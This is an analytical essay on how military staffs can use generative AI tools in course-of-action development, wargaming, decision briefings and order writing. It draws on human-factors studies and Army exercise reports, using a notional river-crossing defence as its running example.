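A follow-up, *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, put the same problems to 27 airline dispatchers, who help plan flights from the ground. Smith et al. (1997) then considered the dispatchers and the 30 pilots together in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*. They found that a suggestion that arrives while people are still working on the problem can change how they assess the situation as well as how they judge the options. A poor suggestion could push them strongly towards a poor decision. For a commander, the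 effect on assessment is more worrying. A staff can quickly replace a bad plan, but if it has also led them to believe wrongly that the enemy is crossing in the north, their next plan will start from the same mistake.

Aerospace America reports that Alaska Airlines' dispatchers accepted 32 percent of the suggestions from a routing tool called Flyways during a six-month trial that began in 2020. The rate alone is not enough to judge whether they rejected the right ones. But Flyways sends its suggestions while a dispatcher is already planning a route, so the dispatcher can compare them with that route.

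### What happened to military teams

Anchoring may be only part of the reason a team in the Army War College game of July 2025 lost half an hour to a plan that ignored its resource limits. Wilcox and Metcalf write that the organisers had discouraged the team from using generative AI at the outset because of what they had seen in earlier games. The team turned to the Donovan tool as soon as the rules allowed it. Making people wait for the tool may therefore do little good unless they produce their own plan in the meantime.

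A team member said "The machine said it was okay" after the players had found the flaw. This was automation bias, because the team member was defending the plan against evidence rather than failing to notice a problem. Wilcox and Metcalf do not describe a comparable team working without the tool, so we cannot tell how long people would have stuck to a flawed plan of their own.

In the exercise two weeks earlier, on a Chinese cyber-attack, the students settled on a policy far less aggressive than the tool's first recommendation, but both the policy and the recommendation left out Taiwan. Disagreeing with what a plan contains is easier than noticing what it omits, so a staff that has strongly challenged the tool's plan may wrongly feel that it has examined the whole problem.

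### Widening the range of ideas

A language model might help a staff think of more options. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) draws lessons from the Marine Corps Command and Staff College, where a few students had access to a language model during four of the planning exercises in the 2024–25 year. The students used it most in the early steps, especially mission analysis, when planners are generating ideas but not yet sorting them. Fewer used it later, though those who did reported better answers.

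Students also turned to the model more when working outside their own specialty. An artillery officer used it eagerly when he had to plan supply or information operations. In the final exercise, when more students worked in their own fields, they often found that the model repeated what they already knew. This makes sense because beginners have more to gain, but they are also less likely to catch a mistake. An experienced logistician could have helped the artillery officer by checking his supply plan.

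Chapa and Cantu relied on surveys and usage rates, which show when students found the model useful but not whether they ended up with a wider range of plans. They also found that students often asked one another instead of the model. They see this as an obstacle to adoption and want teams to include AI output at set checkpoints. But when the supply planner and the operations planner talk, they also build the shared understanding that a headquarters needs when its commander is out of contact. A checkpoint that interrupts that conversation could do more harm than good. Chapa and Cantu's advice that planners compare their own analysis with the model's is easier to accept because it assumes that the planners have done an analysis themselves.

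An AI tool can produce many options that differ little. It could, for example, offer five plans that all send the reserve north, by different roads and at different times. The staff would do better to ask for one plan that assumes the northern river crossing is real, one that assumes it is a decoy, and one that works in either case.

### Terrain and novelty

Critics at the War College argue that language models are unsuited to this step because they cannot reason about terrain or about anything new. *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* (Wilcox and Pfaff, 2025) bases the claim about terrain on a week-long game in May 2025. Donovan, the tool used in the game, guessed at movement times instead of calculating them, could not reason about geography, and could not recall earlier exchanges unless its users managed it carefully. At the river, such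 a tool might write that the reserve needs forty minutes to reach the southern site when it needs ninety.

These faults were serious, but Donovan was still running GPT-4o in July 2025, so the results from this one product don't show the limits of what models can do in late 2026. The memory problem was already shrinking. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes a planning agent that could take in a million tokens (words or parts of words) at once. A model also doesn't need to work out movement times itself if it can use a route-planning program.

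COA-GPT's good scores do not prove that its model could interpret terrain, because people had already reduced the ground to a river and four bridges with coordinates. When Goecks and Waytowich also gave a version of the system an annotated satellite image, its plans without feedback were no better than those of earlier AI systems, while the text-only version's plans were better. The model in that test is now old.

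There is little public evidence on newer systems. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026), which proposes a design for South Korea, says that secrecy has kept published tests of complete planning systems scarce. A staff can run its own small test by asking the tool for twenty movement times over ground the staff has driven, including a few with a bridge closed or a road flooded, and comparing the answers with its records. It should repeat the test whenever the model changes. It should also find out which model it has, because the contract that paid for Donovan did not let the government fund fixes, and the tool's faults remained.

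The claim about novelty is harder to test. Wilcox and Metcalf state it without qualification, but the Modern War Institute's *neocentaur a model for cognitive evolution across the levels of war*, which Wilcox co-wrote, says only that models will suppress novelty "without proper implementation". This milder claim is more plausible. Officers also learn from the past, and a plan can surprise an enemy by combining familiar moves in an unfamiliar way. Training on old text does not prevent a model from finding such a combination.

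A model may offer the conventional plan unless someone asks for another, and an enemy with a similar model could generate the same plan and prepare for it. The staff can ask for options that doctrine would discourage, but it then has to tell the brilliant ones from the absurd ones. Schmitt describes a battalion commander who misjudged his options badly, choosing one that had been included only as filler.

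### Who should draft first

A staff that uses AI to develop courses of action can draft its own plan before seeing the AI's, start from the AI's plan, or have the two drafted separately and then compare them. None of these studies tested all three approaches with a military staff, so the case for choosing any one of them rests on partial evidence. One brigade avoided the choice by not allowing AI in this step.

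*Machine first* is the fastest order. It suits a staff that has only minutes or lacks an important kind of expertise, as many participants in DASH 3 did. But the AI's early suggestions can shape how people see the situation. A staff that has to work this way should ask for plans that rest on different assumptions about the enemy, and examine the plan it prefers as critically as the ones it rejects. Ten minutes of asking what would make the preferred plan fail might have kept several of the pilots from the eastern route.

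In the *human first* approach, the commander and a few planners sketch a plan, and the tool then works out the details. They keep the main decisions and have to look at the ground to make them. The experiment in which people did better on brain teasers after trying them unaided gives this order some support, as does the Portland flight. But people also get attached to their own ideas. If the staff has overlooked an important factor, as a pilot might overlook a headwind, the tool may return a detailed version of the wrong plan, because it will usually build on whatever sketch it receives.

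*Separate drafts* deal with both problems but take some extra time. The staff sketches its plan while one officer, working from the same order and reports, has the tool produce another. Neither draft influences the other until both are ready. The tool needs only minutes, so compared with drafting by hand, this approach requires only one officer's attention and perhaps half an hour to compare the results. The students in Kaber and Endsley's study did badly when they duplicated the computer's work, but a brigade with three hours has time for some duplication.

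For a deliberate plan, having the staff and the AI tool draft separately looks like the best default. When a staff has less than an hour, a quick human sketch followed by use of the tool is a reasonable substitute. A battalion with a single planner can still produce separate drafts if the planner sketches a plan by hand for twenty minutes and then asks the tool for one without describing the sketch. If the prompt included the sketch, any agreement between the two plans might only mean that the tool had followed it.

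The staff should find the reason for each difference between its draft and the tool's before arguing about which plan is better. For example, the staff might keep the reserve at the crossroads while the tool sends it north, because one draft treats the bridging trucks as a possible decoy and the other treats them as the main crossing. The commander then knows what to find out next and can send a drone to look for artillery behind the trucks. If both drafts send the reserve north, their agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem, since both relied on the same reports and perhaps on the same summary of the division's order.

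A machine draft may win this comparison because it looks polished. To make that less likely, the staff can reduce both plans to the same form, a map sketch and five or six lines on what each battalion does and why. Before they open the tool's draft, the planners should write down what their own plan depends on and what would make them abandon it. They will need those notes again if the commander prefers the machine's plan, because someone must then work out the same things for a plan that none of them made.

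## Wargaming and choosing with AI as critic

Once a staff has several courses of action, it wargames them to find out where each would fail, and the commander chooses one. How much of this an AI tool should do depends largely on what the players would have learned by doing the work themselves.

### What the players learn

Suppose the engineers at the river estimate that the enemy needs two and a half hours to build a bridge. The operations officer sends the reserve north, and the intelligence officer then starts a bridge in the south. The reserve needs ninety minutes to get back to the crossroads and another ninety to reach the southern site, so it arrives half an hour too late. The staff plays the turn again with the reserve waiting at the crossroads. From there it can reach either site with an hour to spare, if somebody notices the bridge as soon as work begins.

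The players now know that the plan fails if the warning comes more than an hour late, so someone has to watch both banks all night. If fog grounds the drones, the players will understand at once how serious that is. Staffs record such information needs as *commander's critical information requirements*, the facts a commander must have in time to make a particular decision.

An AI tool can play the enemy in this game. Military Times' *New lab offers generative AI for defense wargaming* (2025) describes plans for a laboratory at Johns Hopkins University where AI agents will act as enemy leaders or staff advisers. The staff can also use a tool to generate questions, such as how the brigade would learn that work on a southern bridge had begun, and answer them themselves. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites evidence that questions designed to make people reason about a model's answers help them spot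 flawed claims.

Alternatively, the tool can play both sides, decide every outcome and report which plan won. Software can run a plan hundreds of times and find rare failures that a tired staff would never reach. But a staff that learns only that a plan won 70 percent of its games does not know what went wrong in the other 30 percent. It would do better to replay a few of the lost games by hand.

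Staffs also have good reason to use a tool as umpire while officers make the moves. War Room (2026) warns that the work of applying rigid rules can crowd out learning in teaching wargames, and reports that a few Army War College seminars used language models to speed up the umpiring.

### The trials at Fort Leavenworth

The Command and General Staff College has tried this in a wargame of two courses of action, which Weist, Kepley and a second student, Major Braxton Musgrove, describe in *Accelerating Decision-Making* (Small Wars Journal, February 2026). They gave the order, Army manuals and handbooks on both sides' capabilities to a model roughly equal to GPT-4.1, and told it to act as an impartial umpire and analyst. Officers chose the friendly moves, and the model worked out the enemy's reactions and the losses.

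For the first course of action, the officers described every friendly action in detail. The results favoured their side so consistently that the officers often had to step in. For the second, they ran two copies of the model in parallel. They gave one a similarly detailed description and the other only the main effort and key tasks. They found the results from the shorter description far more realistic.

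In the third turn, a friendly battalion of three companies had to pin down more than five enemy companies. The model left the battalion at 75 percent of its combat power and cut the enemy to 40 percent. The officers thought this far too optimistic and asked for the reasoning. The model's answer cited the full air and artillery support in the plan, which the officers had unconsciously assumed would achieve little. They reran the turn with weaker support:

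| Artillery | Close air support | Friendly combat power left |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | Effective | 75% |
| Effective | Marginal | 70% |
| Marginal | Effective | 65% |
| Marginal | Marginal | 55% |

The results of the reruns moved in a sensible direction, and Weist and his co-authors conclude that this proved the model's logic sound. But nobody checked the 75 percent figure against a real battle or an established combat model, so the reruns don't show that it is right. They also used the officers' sense of realism to decide which prompt was better, although in turn three they concluded that the same sense had misled them.

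The officers learned that their plan depended on support they had been discounting, so they should now worry about low cloud on the day of the attack. They found this out because they could dispute a single turn and change one input at a time. They would have had much less to dispute if they had been told only that the plan had won.

The paper recommends short prompts, accurate data and leaving the final judgement to people. It also suggests using AI to play the enemy on the grounds that AI has no bias toward friendly forces, but its own results with the detailed prompt count against that claim. The paper says the dispute led to "a deeper understanding of the plan", but the study had no comparison group wargaming by hand, and the paper reports no test of what the officers understood.

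An earlier exercise at the college did have a comparison. *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College*, by Williams, Joyce and colleagues in Small Wars Journal, describes how two groups of 16 officers used a model to wargame an Indo-Pacific campaign on 12 November 2025. The two groups completed nine turns between them in under three hours, while groups working by hand completed one or two each. The groups using the model therefore averaged 4.5 turns, so the article's fivefold gain holds only against the slowest groups working by hand.

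In the sixth turn, the model identified a fuel shortage that the supply planners had missed. The officers corrected the model when it underestimated enemy missile salvos. Williams and colleagues report that the groups using AI identified 40 percent more risks and possible changes to the plan, but do not say how many came from the model. Each turn produced 800 to 1,200 words of results, which take three to five minutes to read at 250 words a minute. The officers checked the results in huddles of 60 to 90 seconds, long enough to discuss only a few points.

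Hauck (2026), in *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration*, describes officers meeting to validate the model's "red reaction", meaning the enemy's move. This changes the intelligence officer's job from inventing the enemy's move to checking it. Inventing the southern crossing requires thinking about what the enemy wants, but an officer checking it may ask only whether it is plausible. A simple remedy is for the intelligence officer to write down their own version of the enemy's move before seeing the model's.

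### Balanced plans that leave out the choice

In *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It’s Not*, Denzel (2026) argues that a plan can survive a wargame and still leave the commander's main decision unmade. He draws on his experience as a Marine planner at US Forces Japan, where planners used language models in their daily campaign planning.

Denzel argues that campaigns fail because nobody decided which objective matters most when resources cannot cover them all, and rarely for lack of information. More data will not settle this, because someone with authority has to choose the priority and answer for it. Language models are very good at producing evenly weighted objectives and complete task lists. A staff used to work for days to produce a plan that coherent, and had to dwell on the hard issues to do it. Now it can have one in minutes, and the commander may approve it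 without noticing that it does not rank the objectives.

At the river, such a plan might call for the brigade to defend both crossing sites, keep the southern road open for the division's counterattack and preserve its reserve. Each goal is reasonable, but the brigade has only one reserve battalion.

A scoring table can hide the choice as well. Suppose a tool scores two plans out of ten for stopping a northern crossing and for stopping a southern one. Sending the reserve north gets 9 and 2, and holding it at the crossroads gets 5 and 7. If *w* is the weight on the northern crossing, the totals are

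north = 9*w* + 2(1 − *w*)

crossroads = 5*w* + 7(1 − *w*)

The crossroads plan wins by 6 to 5.5 with equal weights but loses by 5.8 to 6.2 with 60 percent of the weight on the north. Whoever sets the weights in effect chooses the plan, and if the staff asks for a total without giving weights, the tool will set them.

Human staffs also write balanced plans to avoid an argument, as Denzel acknowledges. A language model can rank objectives when asked, and may give good reasons. His point about authority still holds, because the commander has to answer for the ranking. But his claim that better prompts cannot fix the problem is too strong, because staff can at least ask the model which objective the plan would sacrifice first. The danger is probably smaller in a brigade than in a theatre headquarters, since a brigade's order normally has to name a main effort.

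### Showing where each plan breaks

Denzel's remedy uses the same speed that causes the problem. His team had models generate several accounts of what US Forces Japan is for. Each was coherent but failed at a different point, usually because it put one of the command's roles above another. The planners advised the commander to stop looking for a single account and accept three roles, each with its own priorities. The commander could now see what would have been lost by choosing any of the simpler answers, although a critic could say that the planners' advice also avoided a choice.

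A brigade staff can do the same with its courses of action by attaching a breaking point to each:

- *Reserve north now* meets the likeliest crossing early. It breaks if the enemy starts a bridge in the south, because the reserve is then three hours away.
- *Reserve at the crossroads* can reach either site. It breaks if the warning comes more than an hour late, or if a bad road delays the move by more than an hour.
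- *Reserve split* puts half the battalion near each site. It breaks if the enemy crosses in strength at either.

The commander now has to decide which of these failures the brigade could survive. Losing the southern road would also prevent the division's counterattack, which is a reason to accept a later and harder fight in the north. An AI tool can quickly suggest where the plan could fail, but the staff should check its suggestions in the wargame, because the tool may make up a weakness, and that can mislead a commander as easily as a made-up strength.

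### Explanations and sources

A commander who doubts a tool's advice will naturally ask for its reasons. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested how explanations and links to sources affect whether people agree with a language model's wrong answers. In the study, 308 people received difficult factual questions with answers from a model, some of them wrong. They agreed with 78.2 percent of the wrong answers that had neither an explanation nor links, and with 82.8 percent of those that had only an explanation. Agreement was 68.2 percent with only links and 76.9 percent with both.

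Explanations also raised agreement with correct answers, from 67.2 to 78.2 percent. Based on these figures, people using a tool that is right nine times out of ten would get the most answers right with both an explanation and sources. A commander may still prefer sources alone, because accepting one wrong answer could lose the battle.

People noticed some bad explanations. They agreed with a wrong answer 69.7 percent of the time when its explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3 percent when the explanation was consistent. This fits Denzel's worry about coherence, because errors are harder to notice in a plan without contradictions. Most people (189 of 308) never opened a source.

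Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, put the evidence on the same screen as the AI's verdict. Their 208 participants relied heavily on the evidence when checking claims, but used it less when they also had a written explanation. *From Text to Trust* (2025) found that adding a language model's analysis to AI advice did not significantly change how accurate people were or how much they relied on the advice.

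The reason may be the effort that checking takes. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less work than solving the problem. A drone image with a time and a grid reference is much easier to check than a paragraph on why the enemy will cross in the north.

### Answering before the machine

Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that people have to think before they can accept a machine's answer, usually by committing to their own answer first. According to *AI Watchdog*, forcing has reduced automation bias in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations have, but three forcing designs failed in an experiment where 373 people judged the risk of psychiatric patients becoming violent. *Who Does What?* (2026), a review of the roles people give language models, notes that forcing sometimes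 makes automation bias worse.

Time seems to matter a great deal. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 people to act as city councillors. They read seven documents about polluted water, some of them untrustworthy, and wrote an essay on whether to accept the polluter's offer. They had either 10 or 30 minutes, and access to a language model at different points. The essays earned points mainly for valid arguments and use of the documents:

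| Access to the model | Score with 10 minutes | Score with 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third of the time | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third of the time | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 |

The reversal between the two columns was statistically significant, but the differences between individual groups in the 30-minute column were not. With 30 minutes, people who had the model throughout could summarise about two of the seven documents from memory, compared with three for those without it. People who got the model late wrote essays that were less one-sided than those of people who never had it. Participants' ratings of their own thinking barely differed between groups, so a commander's feeling of having thought hard is poor evidence that they did.

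A randomised trial with doctors gives less support to answering before seeing the AI's analysis. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), had 70 clinicians diagnose written cases. They scored 75 percent without AI, 82 percent when they answered before seeing the model's analysis and 85 percent when they saw it first. The difference between the two AI groups was not significant overall, but doctors who saw the analysis first did 8.9 points better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The model alone scored close to 90 percent, so deferring to it usually helped. Nobody has shown that planning tools are that reliable about an enemy who is trying to deceive them.

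In the same trial, the doctors' answers influenced the model's. When the doctor answered first and the model could see the answer, the model's supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48 percent of sampled cases, compared with 3 percent when the model answered first. A commander who wants a second opinion from a model should therefore leave the first opinion out of the prompt.

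Forcing people to question a finished plan has produced weaker results. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed AI-written plans for writing tasks. Some of the plans contained deliberate errors. People who had to identify a plan's assumptions accepted fewer faulty plans than people who had to imagine a step failing, but neither group differed significantly from people who got no questions. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions group was less accurate than the group without questions. The plans were for jobs such as summarising product reviews, so the study is weak evidence about wargaming, but a staff shouldn't assume that compulsory questions will help.

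### Evidence for and against

Another design, *evaluative AI*, leaves out the recommendation. Miller proposed it in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). The person picks a hypothesis, and the machine supplies evidence for and against it. In the river example, the commander would ask for the evidence for and against a northern crossing, then a southern one.

In *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), this approach improved accuracy and reduced overreliance compared with recommendations, though people rejected slightly more good advice. Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no such improvement when he asked 375 people to estimate the chance that strangers earned more than the median income. He scored them by squared error, where lower is better and always answering 50 percent would score 0.25. People who could call up evidence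 on each side scored 0.230, those with no help 0.200 and those with only a recommendation 0.173, although the differences were not significant.

Only 63 percent of the people who could call up the evidence opened both sides every time. A headquarters can avoid this by having one officer brief the case for each site, so that the commander hears both. In this experiment, a simple statistical model produced the advice, and a language model only put the evidence into sentences. Evaluative AI might do better with conflicting intelligence reports, where the evidence is harder to assemble.

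### A decision briefing at the river

The following briefing combines these designs in a way nobody has tested. It is eight in the evening, the commander must place the reserve by nine, and the staff has wargamed the three plans.

The commander first takes ten minutes alone to write half a page:

- *Choice*: the reserve stays at the crossroads. I am about 70 percent sure.
- *Priority*: I would rather fight late in the north than lose the southern road.
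- *What this depends on*: a warning within an hour of the enemy starting a bridge, and dry roads.
- *What would change my mind*: artillery moving up behind the northern trucks, or proof that the enemy has no bridging equipment left for the south.

Meanwhile, an officer who has not seen this page works with the AI tool. The officer asks it for the evidence for and against a main crossing at each site, with a report number for every item. The officer also asks for the earliest sign that each plan is failing, and tells the tool to leave out scores and recommendations. The tool then plays the enemy against each plan, one move at a time, and the operations officer responds to each move. The intelligence officer looks up the reports that matter most.

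At half past eight, two officers brief the evidence, one for each site, and the commander reads out the half page. Only now does the staff give the page to the tool and ask which of its assumptions has the least support. The commander compares whatever comes up with what he or she wrote:

| What comes up | Reason to change the choice? |
|---|---|
| A new drone image shows guns moving up behind the northern trucks | Yes, once a second source confirms it |
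| The tool produces a persuasive paragraph for the north that cites no new report | No |
| The tool's enemy crosses in the south while fog grounds the drones | Not yet, but the brigade needs scouts on the southern bank tonight |
| A report puts the southern road under water, and an engineer confirms it | Yes, because the reserve can no longer reach the south in time from the crossroads |
| Most of the staff prefers the north | Only if someone can name a fact the commander has missed |

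The commander may also change the choice for a reason not on the half page, since nobody can list every surprise in advance. The commander then writes down the new fact and who checked it, so the night shift knows why the reserve moved.

If the staff has only ten minutes, the results from Zhi and colleagues suggest starting with the tool. The commander can still take thirty seconds to write the line on priority before looking at the screen.

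## Writing the order and using the time saved

Once the commander has chosen a course of action, the staff turns it into an order that the battalions can carry out. Much of this work is clerical, so a generative AI tool can save hours with less risk to the commander's understanding than when it proposes the plan. The headquarters then has to decide how to use those hours.

### The brigade at Fort Polk

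The fullest public account of a brigade planning with generative AI comes from Captains Chris Lajeunesse, Joseph Palazini and James Tulskie, staff officers in the 3rd Mobile Brigade of the 101st Airborne Division. Their account, published by the Modern War Institute at West Point, describes the planning for the brigade's mock war against the Army's resident opposing force at Fort Polk, Louisiana, in April 2026.

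Twelve hours into planning a defence, the lead plans officer put on a headset, stood between a whiteboard and a map, and talked through the operation for 20 minutes. The intelligence and fire support officers added details. One tool transcribed what they said, and another turned the transcript into a draft brigade order in the Army's format. The draft was ready 30 minutes later.

The brigade produced three complete orders, each in about 23 hours. Speaking and drafting took less than an hour of that, so they account for little of the speed. The staff also used AI to pull tasks and deadlines from the division's order, prepare a first version of the mission analysis, and keep timelines and task lists consistent when the plan changed. The executive officer had a tool write awkward questions for a staff meeting, such as what would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack broke through half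 an hour early.

The officers did not use AI to develop courses of action. The plans officer built them by hand at the map, with the commander and the operations officer. The brigade also did not let AI determine the commander's intent, accept risk, authorise fire or sign orders.

The captains believe these decisions belong to command and that an officer can't hand them to a machine. Wright (2026), in *3rd Mobile Brigade Combat Team, 101st Airborne Division Continuous Transformation*, transcribes a June interview in which the brigade's commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, agreed about intent but gave a more practical reason for developing courses of action by hand. He said language models don't really understand three-dimensional space. Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* takes its headline from that remark, but Bell described no test in which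 the tools' plans did worse than the staff's. If a model could interpret terrain well, the captains' objection would still apply but Bell's would not, so a brigade with such a ban should decide which reason it accepts.

The captains list several kinds of error that the staff caught in the tools' output:

- *Wrong unit names*, which could send a task to the wrong battalion.
- *Inverted phase lines*. Units use these lines on the map to coordinate their movements, so swapping two of them can start a move too early or too late.
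- *Invented control measures*, meaning plausible names for things such as boundaries or routes that did not exist in the original order.
- *Wrong timings*, with movement times off by 30 to 60 minutes.

The largest of these timing errors would use up the whole hour the reserve has to spare at the river. The captains call the problem "hidden confidence", because the faulty passages were as polished as the correct ones. They say section chiefs caught the errors by refusing to trust the drafts. They don't say how many errors there were, and they couldn't have listed any that everyone missed.

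This is the unit's own account, and it has no comparison group. The brigade had spent a year building AI into its planning, and a brigade that practised as hard without AI might also have planned faster than most. The reported timings also differ. The captains say the brigade sent its battalions a warning order within one hour of receiving the division's order, while Bell says it could do so in under half an hour. They may be describing different orders, but neither account includes a log to check.

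### Speaking the plan and writing it

The plans officer had to know the plan to talk about it for 20 minutes, and he had to put its moves in sequence in front of two colleagues who could correct him. The experiments on the generation effect give little reason to think he would have learned much more by typing the same content. If he had instead asked the tool for a defence plan and edited the result, he could have produced a similar document without working out the sequence.

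But a tool that drafts from speech can still add content that nobody said. At 150 words a minute, 20 minutes of speech comes to about 3,000 words. A full brigade order has annexes on everything from engineering to signals, so much of its text has to come from elsewhere. Some can come from the division's order and the unit's templates, and the tool may make up the rest. The staff should therefore check the text that didn't come from the speech most carefully. They could have the tool label each sentence as coming from the transcript, the division's order or neither, and start with the last group. The tool will get some labels wrong, so the staff should check the most important times and places whatever their label.

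Writing by hand also exposes decisions that nobody has made. Suppose the plans officer says that the reserve goes south when the enemy starts building a bridge there. An officer writing this as an instruction must state who watches for the bridge, whom they tell and who orders the move. If the staff hasn't decided, the writer has to ask. A tool might write that the scouts will report to brigade headquarters, which will order the move. That sounds sensible, and the staff may not notice that it never discussed this or that the scouts' radios don't reach that far.

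Other officers may also lose some understanding of the plan when the tool writes the order. A logistics officer who writes the supply annex sees every demand on the trucks, and someone who corrects the timeline by hand may discover that two battalions need the same road at the same hour. The captains regard most of this work as churn that kept people from judging the plan, and they are probably right that copying a new time into six documents teaches people little. A staff could keep the useful part by having each section chief dictate the annex for their own field, rather than having the tool infer it from what the plans officer says.

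Many staffs have little to lose by having AI write their orders, because they weren't really writing them before. In 2015 the Center for Army Lessons Learned reported that most units at the training centres simply cut and pasted their daily order from the higher headquarters. The writer might be the planner, the lawyer or the signals officer, and the resulting confusion made it harder for the staff and subordinate units to understand the order.

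Recording the plans officer may preserve reasoning that the standard order format leaves out, because an officer talking at a map may well mention why the staff rejected an option. If the staff keeps the transcript with the order and protects it as carefully, the night shift can look up that reason.

### Brief-backs and rehearsals

No matter how the staff writes the order, the battalions may misunderstand it. The Army has three main checks for this, which the Center for Army Lessons Learned distinguishes by when they happen. Immediately after receiving the order, subordinate commanders give a *confirmation brief*, in which they tell the commander what they have understood. Once they have had time to plan, they give a *back brief*, the Army's name for a brief-back at this stage, in which they explain how they intend to do their part. In a *combined arms rehearsal*, usually held after they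 have issued their own orders, they work through the operation together.

A battalion commander could get through a confirmation brief by repeating the order's wording or having an AI tool summarise it. The back brief is harder to fake because it covers a plan the battalion made itself. But leaders normally give their back briefs one after another, and two plans that each make sense may still conflict.

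The combined arms rehearsal is meant to expose such conflicts. *Synchronizing Operations in Time, Space, Purpose* (Fawley, 2025) describes how the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment, which plays the enemy for visiting brigades at Fort Irwin, conducts one. The participants stand on a large map or terrain model and "fight" the plan instead of briefing it. The intelligence officer speaks as the enemy commander and announces a move. Whoever would see that move says so and explains how they would report it. The artillery responds, then any aircraft, engineers and jammers involved, and finally the ground commanders. The commander asks questions such as how long a move will take.

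At the river, this would reveal the misunderstanding about what the reserve is for. As soon as the intelligence officer announces a bridge in the north, the northern battalion commander counts on the reserve's help, but the reserve commander says she is staying put. The brigade commander can then settle the matter in a minute, hours before the fighting starts.

Fawley writes that the regiment runs more than 24 of these rehearsals a year, always in person, and relies on them to make up for rushed or incomplete orders. That is encouraging for a staff with an AI-written order. But this regiment fights repeatedly over the same ground, so its officers may fill gaps from experience that another brigade lacks. Fawley also offers no comparison with operations that weren't rehearsed.

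Rehearsals can also reveal a gap without closing it. Pitts watched an airborne battalion finish rehearsing a night attack in which four companies would use the same route. One company commander asked which company would go first, and the senior officers realised they had never decided. They quickly chose the order and left. The four company commanders stayed behind and settled much larger gaps among themselves, including who would shoot where, but the battalion's leaders heard none of it. In another battalion, Pitts asked the intelligence officer, the operations officer and the executive officer which decisions their commander was likely to face, and got three different answers.

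Both cases are failures of human planning. They suggest that a headquarters should update the order with changes from the rehearsal, which an AI tool could do well if someone records the discussion. They also show why rehearsal time is valuable, and writing the order faster can provide more of it.

### A budget for the saved hours

Suppose a brigade has 72 hours before an operation. The one-third/two-thirds rule gives its headquarters 24 hours and leaves 48 for subordinates. The Army's guidance, which Pitts quotes, would put 30 percent of the headquarters' time, or 7.2 hours, into mission analysis. In the staff college's trial, AI agents cut that step by 60 percent. A brigade that matched this would save

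24 × 0.30 × 0.60 = 4.3 hours

The college's figure left out checking, so two hours of careful checking would cut the saving to 2.3. Taking the full 4.3 hours, the commander has several choices:

| Use of the saving | Headquarters plans for | Subordinates get | Operation starts after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (planning by hand) | 24 hours | 48 hours | 72 hours |
| More thinking at headquarters | 24 hours | 48 hours | 72 hours |
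| Earlier order | 19.7 hours | 52.3 hours | 72 hours |
| Earlier start, same time for subordinates | 19.7 hours | 48 hours | 67.7 hours |
| Earlier start, one-third rule applied again | 19.7 hours | 39.4 hours | 59 hours |

If the staff uses the saved hours for more thinking, it could nearly double the 4.8 hours that the Army's guidance gives to developing courses of action, or run a full wargame. Bell says that his staff spent a little over four hours wargaming on average, long enough to test several prepared changes to the plan and follow-on operations. But a staff with more time doesn't necessarily think more. Pitts describes a battalion that wrote its order for seizing an airfield weeks in advance. The plan covered the parachute drop in detail, but after that it showed only a route to the airfield and a circle around it. During the fight, the commander discovered that he could not control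 it or even estimate how much of the airfield his troops had cleared. Afterwards, Pitts had him start again with proper guidance to his staff, and they produced a much better plan in 15 minutes. An executive officer who wants the staff to think more should therefore schedule the saved hours for something specific, such as wargaming a second enemy plan.

An earlier order helps the people who have to dig, move and rehearse. If the battalions also keep a third of their time for planning, they get 1.4 of the 4.3 hours and their companies get 2.9. Bell's experience at Fort Polk suggests how much this can help. He says that brigades there usually publish their defence order at about the time the enemy's scouts appear, whereas his was ready 72 hours ahead. His battalions built every obstacle they had planned, rehearsed, and then built more. The defence held against three mock chemical attacks and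 an attempt by robots to break through. Breaking Defense understood the 72 hours to refer to the battalions' own orders, which would have given the soldiers even longer to prepare. AI was only part of the reason for these results, since the brigade also brought more than 500 drones.

An *earlier start* can be the right choice when the enemy is still digging in. The last row of the table shows the danger. If the headquarters plans for 19.7 hours and then mechanically follows the rule of allowing its subordinates twice as long, the operation starts 13 hours sooner, but the subordinates lose 8.6 hours, twice the 4.3 hours that the headquarters saved.

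For a deliberate defence like the one at the river, the best use of the time saved is probably to spend about two hours on a second wargame and give the rest to the battalions by issuing the order earlier. The wargame helps the commander understand the situation, and the extra time lets the battalions find out in rehearsal whether they share that understanding.

### The pull towards speed

Commanders will face pressure to use the time saved to move faster instead. The Department of War promotes Agent Network by promising options within seconds. Bell calls tempo his brigade's advantage, and his captains warn that the advantage will disappear if Russian or Chinese staffs adopt AI faster or more effectively. CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* argues for smaller staffs on the grounds that AI is cutting decision times from days to minutes.

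Companies that sell the tools add to the pressure. Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster* advertises the company's own e-book and promises results from Thunderforge, a project of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, at the American commands for the Pacific and Europe. The advertisement doesn't explain how anyone measured the 36 percent, what they compared it with or whether the plans were any good. A 36 percent reduction would save 8.6 hours out of 24 hours of planning time, but these commands plan whole campaigns, so a brigade has no reason to expect the same.

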